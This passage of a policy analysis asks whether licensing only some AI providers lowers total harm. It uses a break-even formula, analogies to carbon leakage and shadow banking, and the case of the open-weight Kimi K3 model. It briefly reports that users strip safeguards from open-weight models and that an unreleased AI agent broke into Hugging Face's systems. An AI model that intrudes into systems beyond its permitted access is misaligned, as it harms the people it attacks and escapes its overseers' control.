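People switch most readily when the unlicensed product does nearly the same job. XVideos and a flavoured disposable were both close substitutes for what users had lost. Open-weight AI models are close substitutes for many tasks, such as summarising documents or writing simple programs, but less so for the hardest ones, so a single diversion ratio for all AI use would hide this difference.

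People move faster when switching is easy. A pornography viewer can try another site in seconds, and searches for XVideos rose within a month of a law taking effect. Borrowers take out mortgages only occasionally, and lenders need money and staff before they can expand, so displacement in that market took years. AI has both kinds of customer. A programmer on OpenRouter can change models by editing a line of code, whereas a hospital that has tested one model for months will not switch over a short delay. A regulator that measured displacement after three months would count the programmer's switch but miss a hospital that left later, when its contract ended.

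Weak enforcement against unlicensed providers keeps them available as alternatives. In *KSA Works on an EU White List With Google and Holds Fines* (Tupikova, 2026), Groothuizen says that the Dutch gambling regulator hardly ever collects its fines on illegal operators. Fines that these operators rarely pay do little to deter them, while licensees still bear the full cost of complying with the rules.

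Heavy users are the most worrying group for a safety regulator because they often have the strongest reason to avoid a restriction. A €700 deposit limit doesn't affect a gambler who spends €50 a month, but it can stop one who wants to spend €5,000. AI licensing could produce a more extreme version of this pattern. Identity checks and refusals would barely affect someone who wants help with a spreadsheet, but they would give a person planning a cyberattack a good reason to leave licensed providers.

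### A range for AI

A designer could defensibly assume that between 20% and 90% of the ordinary use that an AI licence drives away will move to unlicensed providers, though this range is a judgement from imperfect comparisons. On that assumption, if a licence caused licensed services to lose 5 million requests a day, unlicensed providers would gain between 1 million and 4.5 million of them. The rest would stop or move to other licensed services.

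The low end of the range fits a licence that delays new models but leaves older ones on sale. Many Fable users moved to another Anthropic model during the suspension, and the programmers who lost ChatGPT in Italy showed little sign of switching to Copilot. The Chinese developers' combined share on OpenRouter in June 2026 is consistent even with zero displacement, but a 19-day interruption is too short to justify assuming zero for a permanent law. The school surveys' rough figure of 36% is above the low end, although students had several reasons to give up e-cigarettes altogether.

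The high end of the range applies when a licence closes a popular service while an almost identical free one stays open. The age-check study is consistent with a displacement ratio of up to 94% to one rival, if the two sites began with equal audiences. A ratio of 100% would be too pessimistic for ordinary AI use, because some people will give up a task and others will find a licensed service that still does it.

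The range covers only activity that leaves because of the licence. How much leaves is a separate assumption, and the evidence for it varies just as widely. In the round-number mortgage example, regulation reduced the banks' business by about 17% over eight years, while searches for Pornhub fell by half within three months after it blocked most access. An estimate for a 60-day approval process should start from a much lower figure than one for a ban. Multiplying the share that leaves by the diversion ratio gives the share of licensed activity that moves to unlicensed providers. If 10% leaves and 20–90% of that moves to unlicensed providers, then 2–9% of the original activity has been displaced.

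Better data, especially account records that followed customers from one provider to another, would narrow the range for ordinary use. It would help less with dangerous use, where the ratio depends on whether any unlicensed model can do the particular task. When a closed model first gains a new ability to attack computer networks, users who are refused help may have nowhere else to get it, so diversion for that task is close to zero. Once open-weight models catch up, which took six to seven months for cyber abilities in late 2026, almost everyone refused by licensed services could switch to one. A designer should therefore use a low figure for the first months of a new dangerous ability and one close to 100% after that.

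## Calculating whether a partial licence lowers total risk

Whether a partial licence lowers total harm depends on how much use it displaces, which users leave, and how much safer the remaining use becomes. A short formula combines these quantities to give the break-even share, the largest share of use that can leave before the licence raises total harm.

### The break-even formula

Let the licensed providers' total use before the law equal one unit. Let h0 be the harm per unit of use at those providers before the licence, h1 the harm per unit afterwards, and hU the harm per unit at unlicensed providers. Let s be the share of use that leaves because of the licence, and d the diversion ratio.

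After the licence takes effect, the use that stays, 1 − s, causes h1 per unit. The displaced use, s × d, causes hU per unit. The rest stops and causes no harm. The total is:

(1 − s) × h1 + s × d × hU

The licence lowers risk if this total is below h0. When d × hU is greater than h1, that happens only if:

s < (h0 − h1) / (d × hU − h1)

The fraction divides the harm that the licence prevents if everyone stays by the harm added when a unit of use leaves instead of staying. If d × hU is no greater than h1, departures add no harm, so displacement cannot reverse the gain.

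A designer doesn't always need to estimate s, which is hard to do in advance. If d × hU is below h0, the break-even share is above 100%, so total harm falls even if everyone leaves.

The formula leaves out people who already used unlicensed models because it assumes the licence does not change what they do. It also requires h1 to be lower than h0, because otherwise the licence's conditions produce no gain to offset the displacement.

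### How dangerous the outside has to be

To illustrate the formula with invented numbers, suppose h0 is 1, h1 is 0.4 and d is 0.8. The licence then removes 60% of the harm from use that stays with licensed providers, and 80% of the use that leaves goes to unlicensed providers.

If unlicensed use is twice as harmful as licensed use was before the law, hU is 2 and d × hU is 1.6. The break-even share is then 0.6 / 1.2, or 50%. If unlicensed models are weaker and hU is only 0.7, d × hU is 0.56 and the break-even share is 0.6 / 0.16, or 375%. Since no more than 100% can leave, the licence lowers harm in this case whatever share leaves.

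| Share of use that leaves | Total harm if hU = 2 | Total harm if hU = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 10% | 0.52 | 0.42 |
| 50% | 1.00 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 1.48 | 0.54 |

The answer depends heavily on hU. If unlicensed use were ten times as harmful as use of the licensed providers was before licensing, the break-even share would fall to 8%, and a licence that drove away a tenth of users would increase total harm. The diversion ratio, d, matters less within its plausible range. With hU at 2, raising d from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers the break-even share from 50% to 43%. With the same hU and a d of 0.2, displacement cannot reverse the gain, however many users leave.

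hU is also the number regulators know least about. Weak oversight raises it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) reports that people have already fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. But hU also depends on what the models can do, and lower ability reduces it. The missing oversight probably matters more for a scam email, which needs little ability. For an attack that only the newest closed models can carry out, hU may be close to zero until open-weight models catch up.

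All three harm figures should count only harm that people could not have done as easily with other tools. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) considers the added risk of an open model minimal if it merely repeats what is already cheap and available elsewhere. It also notes that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically. Comparing each new model only with the last one can still mislead, because small increases in risk can add up to a large one, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns. A regulator should therefore also compare the newest unlicensed models with those available when the licence began.

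### When the dangerous users leave first

Suppose 90% of the people who want to misuse AI leave, with hU at 2 and the other numbers unchanged. Harm from this group becomes 0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.8 × 2 = 1.48, almost 50% more than before the licence. This can happen even if few ordinary customers move.

The overall share of requests that leave would hide the departure of dangerous users. Suppose dangerous users make 1% of requests but cause 90% of the harm, and 90% of them leave, compared with 2% of ordinary users. Then only 2.9% of all requests leave the licensed providers. A regulator who put 2.9% into the formula would conclude that harm had fallen by 57%, when it had risen by 37%. The regulator has to weight each departing user by the harm they caused before the licence, which makes s about 81%. Dutch gambling showed a similar gap between the share of players on illegal sites and the share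 of losses there.

The diversion ratio among dangerous users matters much more than the ratio among all users. If 90% of dangerous users leave licensed providers, the licence still lowers the harm they cause as long as fewer than about 53% of those who leave find an unlicensed model that works for them.

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) gives a reason to expect different ratios for different attackers. It models a choice between controlled access to a dangerous model and several forms of open release. Sophisticated attackers can steal a model, distil one or use a foreign one, so restriction only delays them. Opportunists lack those options and mostly depend on easy public access. A licence is therefore more useful against a teenager who would give up after two refusals than against a state intelligence agency.

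Restriction also delays defenders, such as the volunteers who maintain open-source software. In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers take about 1.05 years on average to find an adequate substitute, and defenders take 1.43 years. After one year, about 61% of the attackers and 50% of the defenders would have one. Commey shows that restriction leaves attackers with more access over time than defenders if and only if attackers find substitutes faster.

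This result does not make open release the better policy, because release would also help opportunists and nobody could undo it. Commey tested 2,048 combinations of assumptions, and controlled access was the best policy in 18% of them. That share fell to 8% with a narrower range of assumptions and rose to 32% with a wider one, so it reflects the choice of assumptions more than real-world conditions.

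### How long the protection lasts

The formula's result holds only at one point in time, because the diversion ratio for a dangerous ability rises from near zero toward one as open-weight models catch up.

Suppose open-weight models take six months to catch up, as they roughly did for cyber abilities in late 2026, and 90% of dangerous users leave the licensed providers at once. Without a licence, these users would all together cause one unit of harm a month. With a licence, they cause 0.04 units a month at first, from the 10% who stay, and 1.84 a month once those who left have a model that works. The licence therefore prevents 5.76 units of harm in the first six months and then adds 0.84 a month, which cancels the early gain about seven months after open-weight models catch up.

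That calculation probably overstates the later loss, because some of these users would have moved to an unmonitored model anyway once it was good enough. It also assumes that nobody uses the first six months to prepare. If software companies fix enough flaws in that time to cut the ability's later damage to a tenth, with or without a licence, the licence adds only 0.084 a month to that damage, which takes almost six years to cancel the early gain. Preparation therefore helps more than a slightly longer lag.

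A head start for defenders helps only if they can use it quickly. In one of Commey's examples, chosen defenders get a model a year before the public and need two years on average to put protection in place, while attackers find a substitute in three months on average. A given defender has only an 11% chance of finishing before the public release and before attackers find a substitute. Even an unlimited head start would not raise that chance much, because attackers would still usually find a substitute first.

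A review before release also shortens a licensed developer's lead, by an amount that depends on how much followers learn from that developer. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) models a follower that advances through its own research, which continues whatever the leader does, and through diffusion, the knowledge it picks up from the leader. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows as the follower catches up.

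In the simple version of the model, own research proceeds at a constant speed a, diffusion closes a share δ of the gap each month, and the gap at the moment the leader halts is G. The follower catches up after:

(1/δ) × ln(1 + δG/a) months

If a follower is six months behind and would need twelve months to catch a leader that stopped completely, about 80% of the follower's progress must have come from diffusion. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so the 80% follows from assumptions and nobody has measured it.

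Gan's leader stops doing research, whereas a licensed developer awaiting approval only stops releasing models. If followers learn only from released models, the same equations apply. A two-month wait would cut the lead from six months to about 4.2. The leader would then resume releasing models at its old pace, each two months later than it would have been, and the lead would regain half the loss in about five months. If followers relied entirely on their own research, the lead would fall to four months and stay there. The actual effect is probably between these two cases, since followers also learn from research papers and from staff who change jobs, which a release delay does not stop.

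A lead measured in months when the law passes can also shrink as followers get more chips. In Gan's main scenario, a follower needs 12 months to catch a paused leader at the start, but only 8.6 months to close the same gap in ability if it begins a year later. A follower with as much computing power as the leader would need 4.4 months at the start.

Gan finds that restraint by one country can still greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe. In the scenario, that risk is 80% when both countries race. If the leader alone pauses for 12 months and continues safety research, it falls to 29%, almost as low as the 27% when both pause. But some domestic rules backfire. A monthly ceiling on the leader's risk makes the leader's own catastrophe less likely but raises the global probability, because it slows the leader late in the race, when the follower can catch up with very capable AI of its own.

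These percentages are illustrative and depend heavily on the assumption that the first country to reach the final level of ability ends the danger from both. Under that assumption, a 24-month pause by both countries leaves a 7% chance of catastrophe. If each country instead remains dangerous until it reaches that level itself, the chance is 79%. The equivalent assumption for a partial AI licence is that a careful leader can protect everyone from careless followers. Some defensive work, such as fixing flaws in widely used software, might provide that protection, but a licence does not guarantee it.

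### Power stations and banks outside the rules

*Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage* (Fowlie, 2009) modelled limits on carbon dioxide from California's electricity sector. In the simulation, a rule that exempted out-of-state producers achieved only about a third of the reductions of a rule that covered everyone, at more than twice the cost per ton.

A licence can therefore pass the break-even test and still be poor value. Suppose a complete AI licence would prevent 60 units of harm for $60 million. If a partial licence performed as in Fowlie's results, it would prevent 20 units for more than $40 million, which is a third of the benefit for more than two-thirds of the cost. In the AI example with hU at 2, the licence achieves only a third of its potential gain if a third of use leaves licensed providers.

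Environmental economists often express the problem as a leakage rate, the extra emissions outside the rules divided by the cut inside them. If the rate is above 100%, the rule raises total emissions. *Carbon Leakage under Incomplete Environmental Regulation* gives simple formulas for estimating the rate from information about an industry, and its illustrative figure for European steel is 25–30%, possibly much higher. In the AI example where a third of use leaves the licensed providers, leakage is high, at 73%, but the licence still lowers total risk.

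Carbon is easier to count than AI harm because a ton of carbon dioxide does the same damage whoever emits it. A regulator can calculate the effect on emissions from how much electricity moved to a new supplier and how dirty that supplier is. Counting the AI requests that moved isn't enough to calculate the effect on harm, because the regulator still doesn't know which ones were dangerous. Power lines also limit how much electricity can be imported, while a model file can spread as fast as people can download it.

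The best-known argument that stricter rules can increase risk comes from banking. *Shadow Banking and Bank Capital Regulation* (Plantin, 2015) describes banks that borrow too much because other people bear part of the cost of their failure. A regulator limits their borrowing but cannot see their deals with money market funds, which take savers' cash and invest it. Plantin calls this "unlicensed banking".

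A fund that buys a claim on a bank's loans cannot tell whether the bank needs cash for a good investment or knows that the loans are bad, so it pays less than the claim would fetch in the regulated market. If it pays 20% less and the regulator makes the bank cut its regulated borrowing by $80, the bank must sell claims that would fetch $100 in the regulated market to replace that cash. Over a certain range, banks fully replace the borrowing that the regulator forbids, so tightening the limit leaves them with as much cash as before and passes more risk to savers.

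In this model, a regulator facing active shadow banks has two sensible choices. It can loosen the limit until the hidden market is no longer worth using, or it can make the limit very strict, which pushes some banks into the hidden market but makes the rest very safe. Limits in between can be the worst, and which extreme is better depends on how many banks are likely to enter the hidden market. A moderately strict AI licence could have a similar problem if its paperwork drove users away while its safety conditions were too weak to lower h1 much.

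But Plantin's result depends on banks replacing all the money they lose. In another version of the model, each further hidden sale costs more than the last, and tighter limits can reduce total risk. AI use looks more like this version. A company can easily move its translation work to an open-weight model, but its hardest programming tasks are more difficult to move, so some will stay with licensed providers.

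In an extension of the model, selection can also run in the opposite direction. If the regulator cannot tell safe loans from risky ones, banks prefer to move their safest loans to the hidden market, where buyers trust them more, and leave the riskier ones in the regulated system. Something similar could happen with AI if routine work moves to cheap open-weight models while difficult work, including the most hazardous, stays with the best closed ones. In that case a large s would do little damage.

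Begenau and Landvoigt, in the later *Financial Regulation in a Quantitative Model of the Modern Banking System*, also found that tighter capital requirements enlarge shadow banking, but that they make the financial system as a whole safer. Tighter rules remove a subsidy that ordinary banks get from deposit insurance, so shadow banks face less pressure to take risks to compete. The GW Regulatory Studies Center (2022) describes the added risk from shadow banks in this model as small compared with the large reduction in risk at regulated banks. Begenau and Landvoigt disagree with Plantin largely about how dangerous the unregulated sector becomes, which is also the main uncertainty about licensing only some AI providers.

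### A weak AI rule that lowers safety

A rule can also raise harm before anyone leaves, by making h1 higher than h0. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that makes a general-purpose model and a specialist company that adapts it, for example for hospitals. Customers pay more for a safer product, and the two companies share the revenue. The developer first decides how much to spend on safety, then the specialist decides how much to add. Each extra improvement costs a company more than the last.

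In the simplest version, with equal costs and an equal split of revenue, each company adds 0.25 units of safety when there is no law, so the final product has 0.5. If a law requires the specialist, but not the developer, to deliver at least 0.4, the developer can spend nothing on safety because it knows the specialist must reach 0.4 anyway. The developer loses a little revenue but saves its whole safety budget, so its profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.2. The specialist's profit falls from 0.1875 to 0.04, which is still better than quitting. The final product has 0.4 units of safety, a fifth less than without the law.

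Laufer and colleagues proved that some weak rule backfires in this way whenever only the specialist is regulated and the companies share the revenue, at least when safety is the only thing the companies choose. A requirement at or above the unregulated safety level cannot backfire in this way. Regulating both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the specialist must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than without rules, because neither can leave the safety work to the other.

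Most proposals for frontier licensing regulate the developer, so this argument applies more to rules about risky uses, which IBM's Christina Montgomery preferred to licensing in 2023. It would also apply to a licence that covered only hosts or companies that build on other people's models. The formal model assumes perfect enforcement and has no rival developers, so it doesn't cover what happens when the specialist can switch to an open-weight model. The developer might then keep investing in safety to avoid losing the customer, or the specialist might choose the cheapest model that lets it meet the standard.

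Two related models leave much the same gap. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) finds that competition among the companies that use an AI model generally leads its developer to invest more in safety, because unsafe models cost those companies money and they will pay more for a safer one. The paper leaves competing and open-weight developers mainly to future work. *Modeling the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025) does include the choice that an exemption for open weights creates, since its developer decides how open to be after a regulator announces what counts as open source.

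### Catastrophes, accidents and lost benefits

The break-even formula uses averages, which work badly for rare catastrophes. Suppose a licence cuts everyday harm from 100 units a year to 40, but displacement raises the yearly chance of a 10,000-unit catastrophe from 0.5% to 1%. Expected harm falls from 150 to 140, so the licence passes the test even though it doubles the chance of catastrophe. A government might reasonably reject such a licence, particularly if society could not recover from the catastrophe. It should calculate everyday and catastrophic harm separately and decide in advance how much extra risk of catastrophe it would accept, if any.

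The formula also misses accidents inside laboratories before a model has any customers, because it measures harm per unit of use. Gan distinguishes the danger of using a powerful model from the danger of training a stronger one whose properties nobody yet knows. A licence for training could reduce the second danger even if every customer left. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) suggests that governments could have models tested continuously while developers use them internally, since some risks appear or grow during development.

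The numerator can also include the effects of laboratory safety. If better practices in licensed laboratories prevent another 0.3 units of harm, the break-even share in the hU = 2 example rises from 50% to 75%. If the licence instead pushes training into less secure laboratories and adds 0.3 units of harm, the share falls to 25%.

The formula counts use that stops as pure gain, although most AI use is beneficial. Suppose 20% of use leaves licensed providers and 80% of that moves to unlicensed ones (d = 0.8). Then 4% of the original use stops, and total harm falls from 1 to 0.64. The loss outweighs this reduction if each unit of lost use was worth more than nine times the average harm per unit before the licence. Ordinary requests could easily be worth that much. The true loss is larger, because people who stay may face delays and refusals, and those who switch may get a worse model.

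Some of the lost use would have prevented harm. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which considers how developers should give cyber defenders access to AI, warns that denying access by default may limit the experiments that companies need to turn a new ability into a security product. In Commey's model, the benefits of access affected the choice of policy at least as much as the speed at which attackers found substitutes did. A regulator therefore needs to estimate the losses to honest users as carefully as it estimates what dangerous users will switch to.

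## Reaching open-weight and foreign providers

A government can reduce the harm that people do with unlicensed models by regulating other companies and people between the training of a model and the damage it helps to cause. It can regulate the cloud company that rents out chips for training, the host that runs the finished model, the business that builds a product on it, the user who asks for something hazardous, or the supplier of materials that an attack would need. The table compares how far each of these controls reaches the four groups that a licence does not cover: open-weight developers, foreign developers, firms below the threshold and firms that ignore the law.

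| Who must follow the rule | Outside groups it can reach | Main cost | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Open-weight developers before release; foreign ones that want local business | Testing and delay | Developers with nothing to lose locally |
| Training cloud | All four, if the training run is large | Lost cloud sales and trade disputes | Small runs; models that already exist |
| Host | All four, while a host runs the model | Filters, records and less privacy | Private copies; hosts abroad |
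| Deploying business | All four, if the business obeys | Loss of cheap models | Criminals |
| User of hazardous functions | All four, on services that check users | Identity checks for honest experts | Private copies |
| Supplier of physical materials | All four | Screening every order | Harm that needs no materials; suppliers that do not screen |

Kimi K3 is a useful example for these control points because its developer, Moonshot AI, is based in Beijing and publishes the model's weights. Moonshot launched K3 as an online service in mid-July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot called it the largest open model in the world, according to China Money Network's *Moonshot AI Reportedly in Talks to Enter U.S. Big Three Cloud Platforms* (2026). An improved version, K3.1 Pro, followed in October. Willison wrote that no open-weight model had scored so highly against frontier models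 before.

### What only the developer can do

A developer chooses the training data, so it can weaken a dangerous ability before anyone downloads the model. Moonshot says it did this with K3.1 Pro by removing material about cyberattacks. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the company's own results on a test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained with that material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. The earlier K3 solved 33.3%, so removing the material eliminated about a sixth of the improvement, and the released model was still much better at hacking than K3.

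Moonshot decided how much to remove. A regulator could have set that limit through a licence, but Moonshot did not need American permission to publish a file from Beijing.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) and Britain's AISI published joint test results for K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for publishing the model's weights. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model at hacking in June. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. On a separate set of 41 software flaws, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so on about 20.

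K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The simulated network had no defenders, so the result shows a danger mainly to small, poorly protected organisations. CAISI also calls the assessment preliminary, because the way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests officials could run.

The officials had time to test K3 only because Moonshot offered the model as a service first and planned to publish the weights 11 days later. The planned gap for K3.1 Pro was 12 days. A foreign regulator can test a model during such a gap without the developer's help, but it cannot extend the gap, and Moonshot could publish its next model's weights on the day the service launches.

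### Whether open weights should need approval

K3 set off an argument in Washington about open-weight models. The administration considered acting against them, including by sanctioning Chinese laboratories it accused of stealing American research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026).

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had already proposed mandatory testing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June. He compared frontier models to aircraft, which need a safety certificate before they can carry passengers. An independent assessor would test every model above a compute threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block or reverse a release.

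In a July post for Anthropic, Amodei said the tests should cover both open and closed models but exempt less capable ones, such as those from start-ups and universities. He denied ever wanting to ban open-weight models and called those without dangerous abilities "a public good". He argued for testing before release because the developer cannot withdraw published weights and can hardly monitor how people use them. He was most worried about biology, where an attacker might need only a capable model and materials that are easy to buy, while a defence could take years to manufacture and distribute.

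Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and other companies took a different position in an open letter of 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The signatories conceded that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they argued that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that outside researchers can find flaws in a model they can inspect, and that when people rely on a few closed models, a failure in any one of them does great damage. Open weights also let a hospital or factory choose a cheaper model and keep control of its own data. The signatories warned that "premature restrictions" could push innovation overseas.

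A recent incident provides some support for the point about defenders. In July an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into systems at Hugging Face, which stores and distributes open models. Hugging Face said it used the Chinese model GLM-5.2 in its response, according to the commentary *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026).

Both sides have money at stake. Anthropic sells access to closed models, so a delay for open competitors would help it. Nvidia sells chips, and Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) notes that it gains from every additional model that creates demand for them. OpenAI and Google did not sign the letter at first, according to The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights*. By 3 August, it had more than 270 signatories, including OpenAI and Google but still not Anthropic.

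The signatories and Amodei disagree less than it seems, since both oppose prohibition and the signatories favour rigorous evaluation. They do not say whether a government should be able to make that evaluation compulsory and block a model that fails. They want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", whereas Amodei wants to act on test results before any harm occurs. Waiting for evidence of harm suits products that the maker can recall, but a developer cannot recall published weights.

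A better objection to Amodei's proposal is that the same test would treat open and closed models differently. Suppose an open model and a closed model can both help with a virus, but the closed model's developer blocks such requests. An assessor could pass the closed model because of its safeguards. The assessor would have to judge the open model as if it had none, because users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, as CAISI wrote of GLM-5.2. Beyond a certain level of ability, a neutral testing rule would therefore effectively ban open weights unless developers could permanently remove the dangerous part of a model. Amodei's July post mentions research on "modular training strategies" as a possible solution. Moonshot's filtering is a simpler attempt, although a determined user can train some of the missing knowledge back in.

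This difference in treatment is defensible for biological weapons, where one misuse could kill a great many people. It is harder to defend for hacking, because the same ability helps programmers find and fix flaws, and K3 was well behind the closed models that defenders could already use. An approval rule could therefore set a strict limit for biology and make approval for cyber abilities depend on how much a new model adds to what people can already download.

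A domestic rule would still apply mainly to domestic developers. Amazon would have to wait for approval before publishing the next version of Ergo, while Moonshot could publish a new version of Kimi without it. Some American customers would then choose Kimi because it was newer, which is what the letter's signatories fear. Amodei accepts that testing would have to be global to be effective, and that China would need to take part.

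In November, Amodei (2026) added more demanding proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which sets out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the company, limits on how fast AI improves itself, and control over the pace of the whole frontier. Terry (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that the proposals met a cool reception outside Anthropic. Evaluators inside a company could catch dangers that a test before release would miss, but only if the company lets them in. Amodei's plan therefore treats coordination with China as a separate task for the US government.

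### Rules for anyone who serves a market

A country can apply its rules to every company that sells there, wherever the company is based. The EU's AI Act works this way. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, and its preamble lists offering the model for download as one way of doing so. It also covers foreign companies whose AI systems produce output that is used in the EU. The Act excludes systems that are exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) finds the same exclusion in many other countries' laws.

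Open-source developers have lighter duties under the Act. To qualify, they must let anyone use, change and share the model, and must publish its weights and information about its design. Developers who qualify do not have to prepare technical documents for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training data.

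If K3 counts as a systemic risk, these exemptions end, and Moonshot has to assess and reduce the model's risks and report serious incidents, just as OpenAI would. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model from the market. Moonshot has good reason to obey if it wants to sell subscriptions to Europeans, but a group of volunteers that earns nothing in Europe has little reason to.

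The Commission's July 2025 guidelines address some of the obvious ways around the law. If a developer clearly excludes the EU from the places where people can use its model, a European company that then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU takes on the developer's duties. This gives the regulator a local company to deal with, but that company may know very little about how a developer such as Moonshot trained the model.

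The guidelines also make a company that alters someone else's model responsible for the result as a developer if, as a rough guide, the alteration used more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For a model that took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold would be 10²⁵. This spares thousands of small companies from paperwork, but removing a model's refusals takes a tiny fraction of that compute, so the most worrying alterations fall far below the threshold.

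The main drawback of a market-access rule is that some developers will stay away, so European customers will get their models late or not at all. That risk is acceptable for a large market because few developers want to lose access to it. A country of ten million people has much less influence over a company in Beijing.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Countries could combine their markets. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization that would certify national governments instead of firms. It would be modeled on the international bodies for aviation, shipping and anti-money laundering, which check whether each country's rules and enforcement are good enough.

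In the version they describe, a certified country would license the training and release of models above about 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in current American laws, though they expected the number to change. It would also license data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips, and AI companies that use a lot of compute. The licensed data centres could not serve an unlicensed developer. Countries without the money or staff to inspect AI companies could ask the organisation to do it for them.

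Trade restrictions would give the certificate its value. Members would refuse to import products made using AI from an uncertified country, and could refuse to export chips to that country. In the stricter form of the proposal, a member that did not enforce these restrictions would lose its own certificate. International agreements often fail because each government hopes another will punish violators, but this rule would give every member a reason to do so itself.

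This arrangement gives a country a reason to join, and to stay, only while members buy enough of its exports. Suppose a country earns $10 billion a year from AI exports, and meeting the standard would cost it $2 billion. Joining makes sense if members buy more than 20% of its exports. If they buy 30%, the country joins, but if a member that buys 15% then leaves, the remaining members buy only 15%, and the country has a reason to leave too. Trager and colleagues warn that the departure of a few important markets could set off a series of such departures.

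The main objection is that the major powers may never join. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council agree much less about AI than about aviation or the spread of nuclear weapons. A country that is behind in AI might use inspections to learn its rivals' secrets, so a country that is ahead would refuse them. Their design therefore leaves the inspection of leading companies to national regulators. It could also reserve board seats for the countries with the most advanced AI, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear technology. If some major powers still refused to join, friendly countries could start without them. This smaller group could act sooner and share secrets more easily, but countries outside it would have less reason to regard its rules as legitimate.

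A club without China would not cover Moonshot, the Chinese developer of Kimi. The import ban would do little to limit the use of Kimi, because anyone can download the weights for free and customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer used them to design a part. The United States might not qualify for certification, since its voluntary review exempts open-weight models. If it did not qualify, every member would have to choose between restricting trade with the United States and abandoning the rule.

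A narrower agreement is more plausible. Amodei notes that the White House took steps in September 2026 to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In his July post, he suggested that China might cooperate on preventing AI-assisted biological weapons because they threaten its own people too. An agreement to test every capable model for only that danger would still let Moonshot publish most of what it makes.

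### The cloud that trains the model

Export limits on chips do not require the developer's consent, so the United States has already applied them to Moonshot. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of acquiring servers with Nvidia's restricted GB300 chips and using others in Thailand, probably to train its models. Stan (2026) reports in *White House* that Nvidia's chief executive disagreed.

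American law limited sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies but let them rent the same chips from cloud companies in other countries. In early November the Chinese company Moonshot was trying to rent Nvidia chips in Europe, according to Hess (2026), *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. The US government then announced a rule to restrict this remote access. That same week Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal to use chips in an Indonesian data centre, according to The Information's *China's Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*.

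The remote-access rule had a clearer effect on Moonshot's plans than anything else governments did about Kimi in 2026. But the company had already published K3.1 Pro, so the rule can affect only its later models. The effect may also shrink if Moonshot finds other chips or learns to use fewer.

The November rule applies to Moonshot because the company is Chinese. A cloud rule designed to support a licence would instead depend on whether the customer had one. It could catch domestic companies that ignore the law, because a cloud operator can see that a customer has used thousands of chips for two months. It would rarely catch a small team altering an existing model, because that work looks like any other customer's.

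Cloud rules are also the best way to slow a model its developer doesn't intend to release. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous Chinese model might be trained in secret for the army or the security services. Neither a release licence nor a market-access rule would affect such a model, but its developer would still need chips. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and gains when they have fewer chips, but its point about secret models is sound.

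The burden falls largely on other countries. An Indonesian data centre lost a customer because of an American rule, and Indonesia's government had no say in it. A country that uses this control point often will give others a reason to buy chips elsewhere when they can.

### The host that runs it

Hosts matter more for K3 than for most open-weight models because K3 is so large. Even compressed to half a byte per parameter, it takes up 1.4 terabytes, more than 40 times the memory of a good laptop. Most companies that want to use K3 will therefore send their requests to someone else's servers.

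In August Moonshot was in early talks with Microsoft, Amazon and Google about hosting K3 on their clouds, according to a Reuters report summarised by China Money Network. Moonshot wanted up to 30% of the resulting revenue. Those three companies have offices, assets and government contracts in the United States, so an American regulator could influence how they offered K3 without dealing with Moonshot.

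A host can filter requests, keep records and close abusive accounts, much as the developer of a closed model can. A government could require hosts to do this for any model with dangerous abilities, regardless of who developed it or how little it cost to train. It could also bar hosts from offering capable models that nobody has tested.

Such a rule would cost hosts money, since each new model needs a filter that works with it. Large clouds could afford this more easily than small hosts. Some customers would also lose the privacy that attracted them to open weights, because a company that does not want a closed developer to read its requests may not want a host to read them either.

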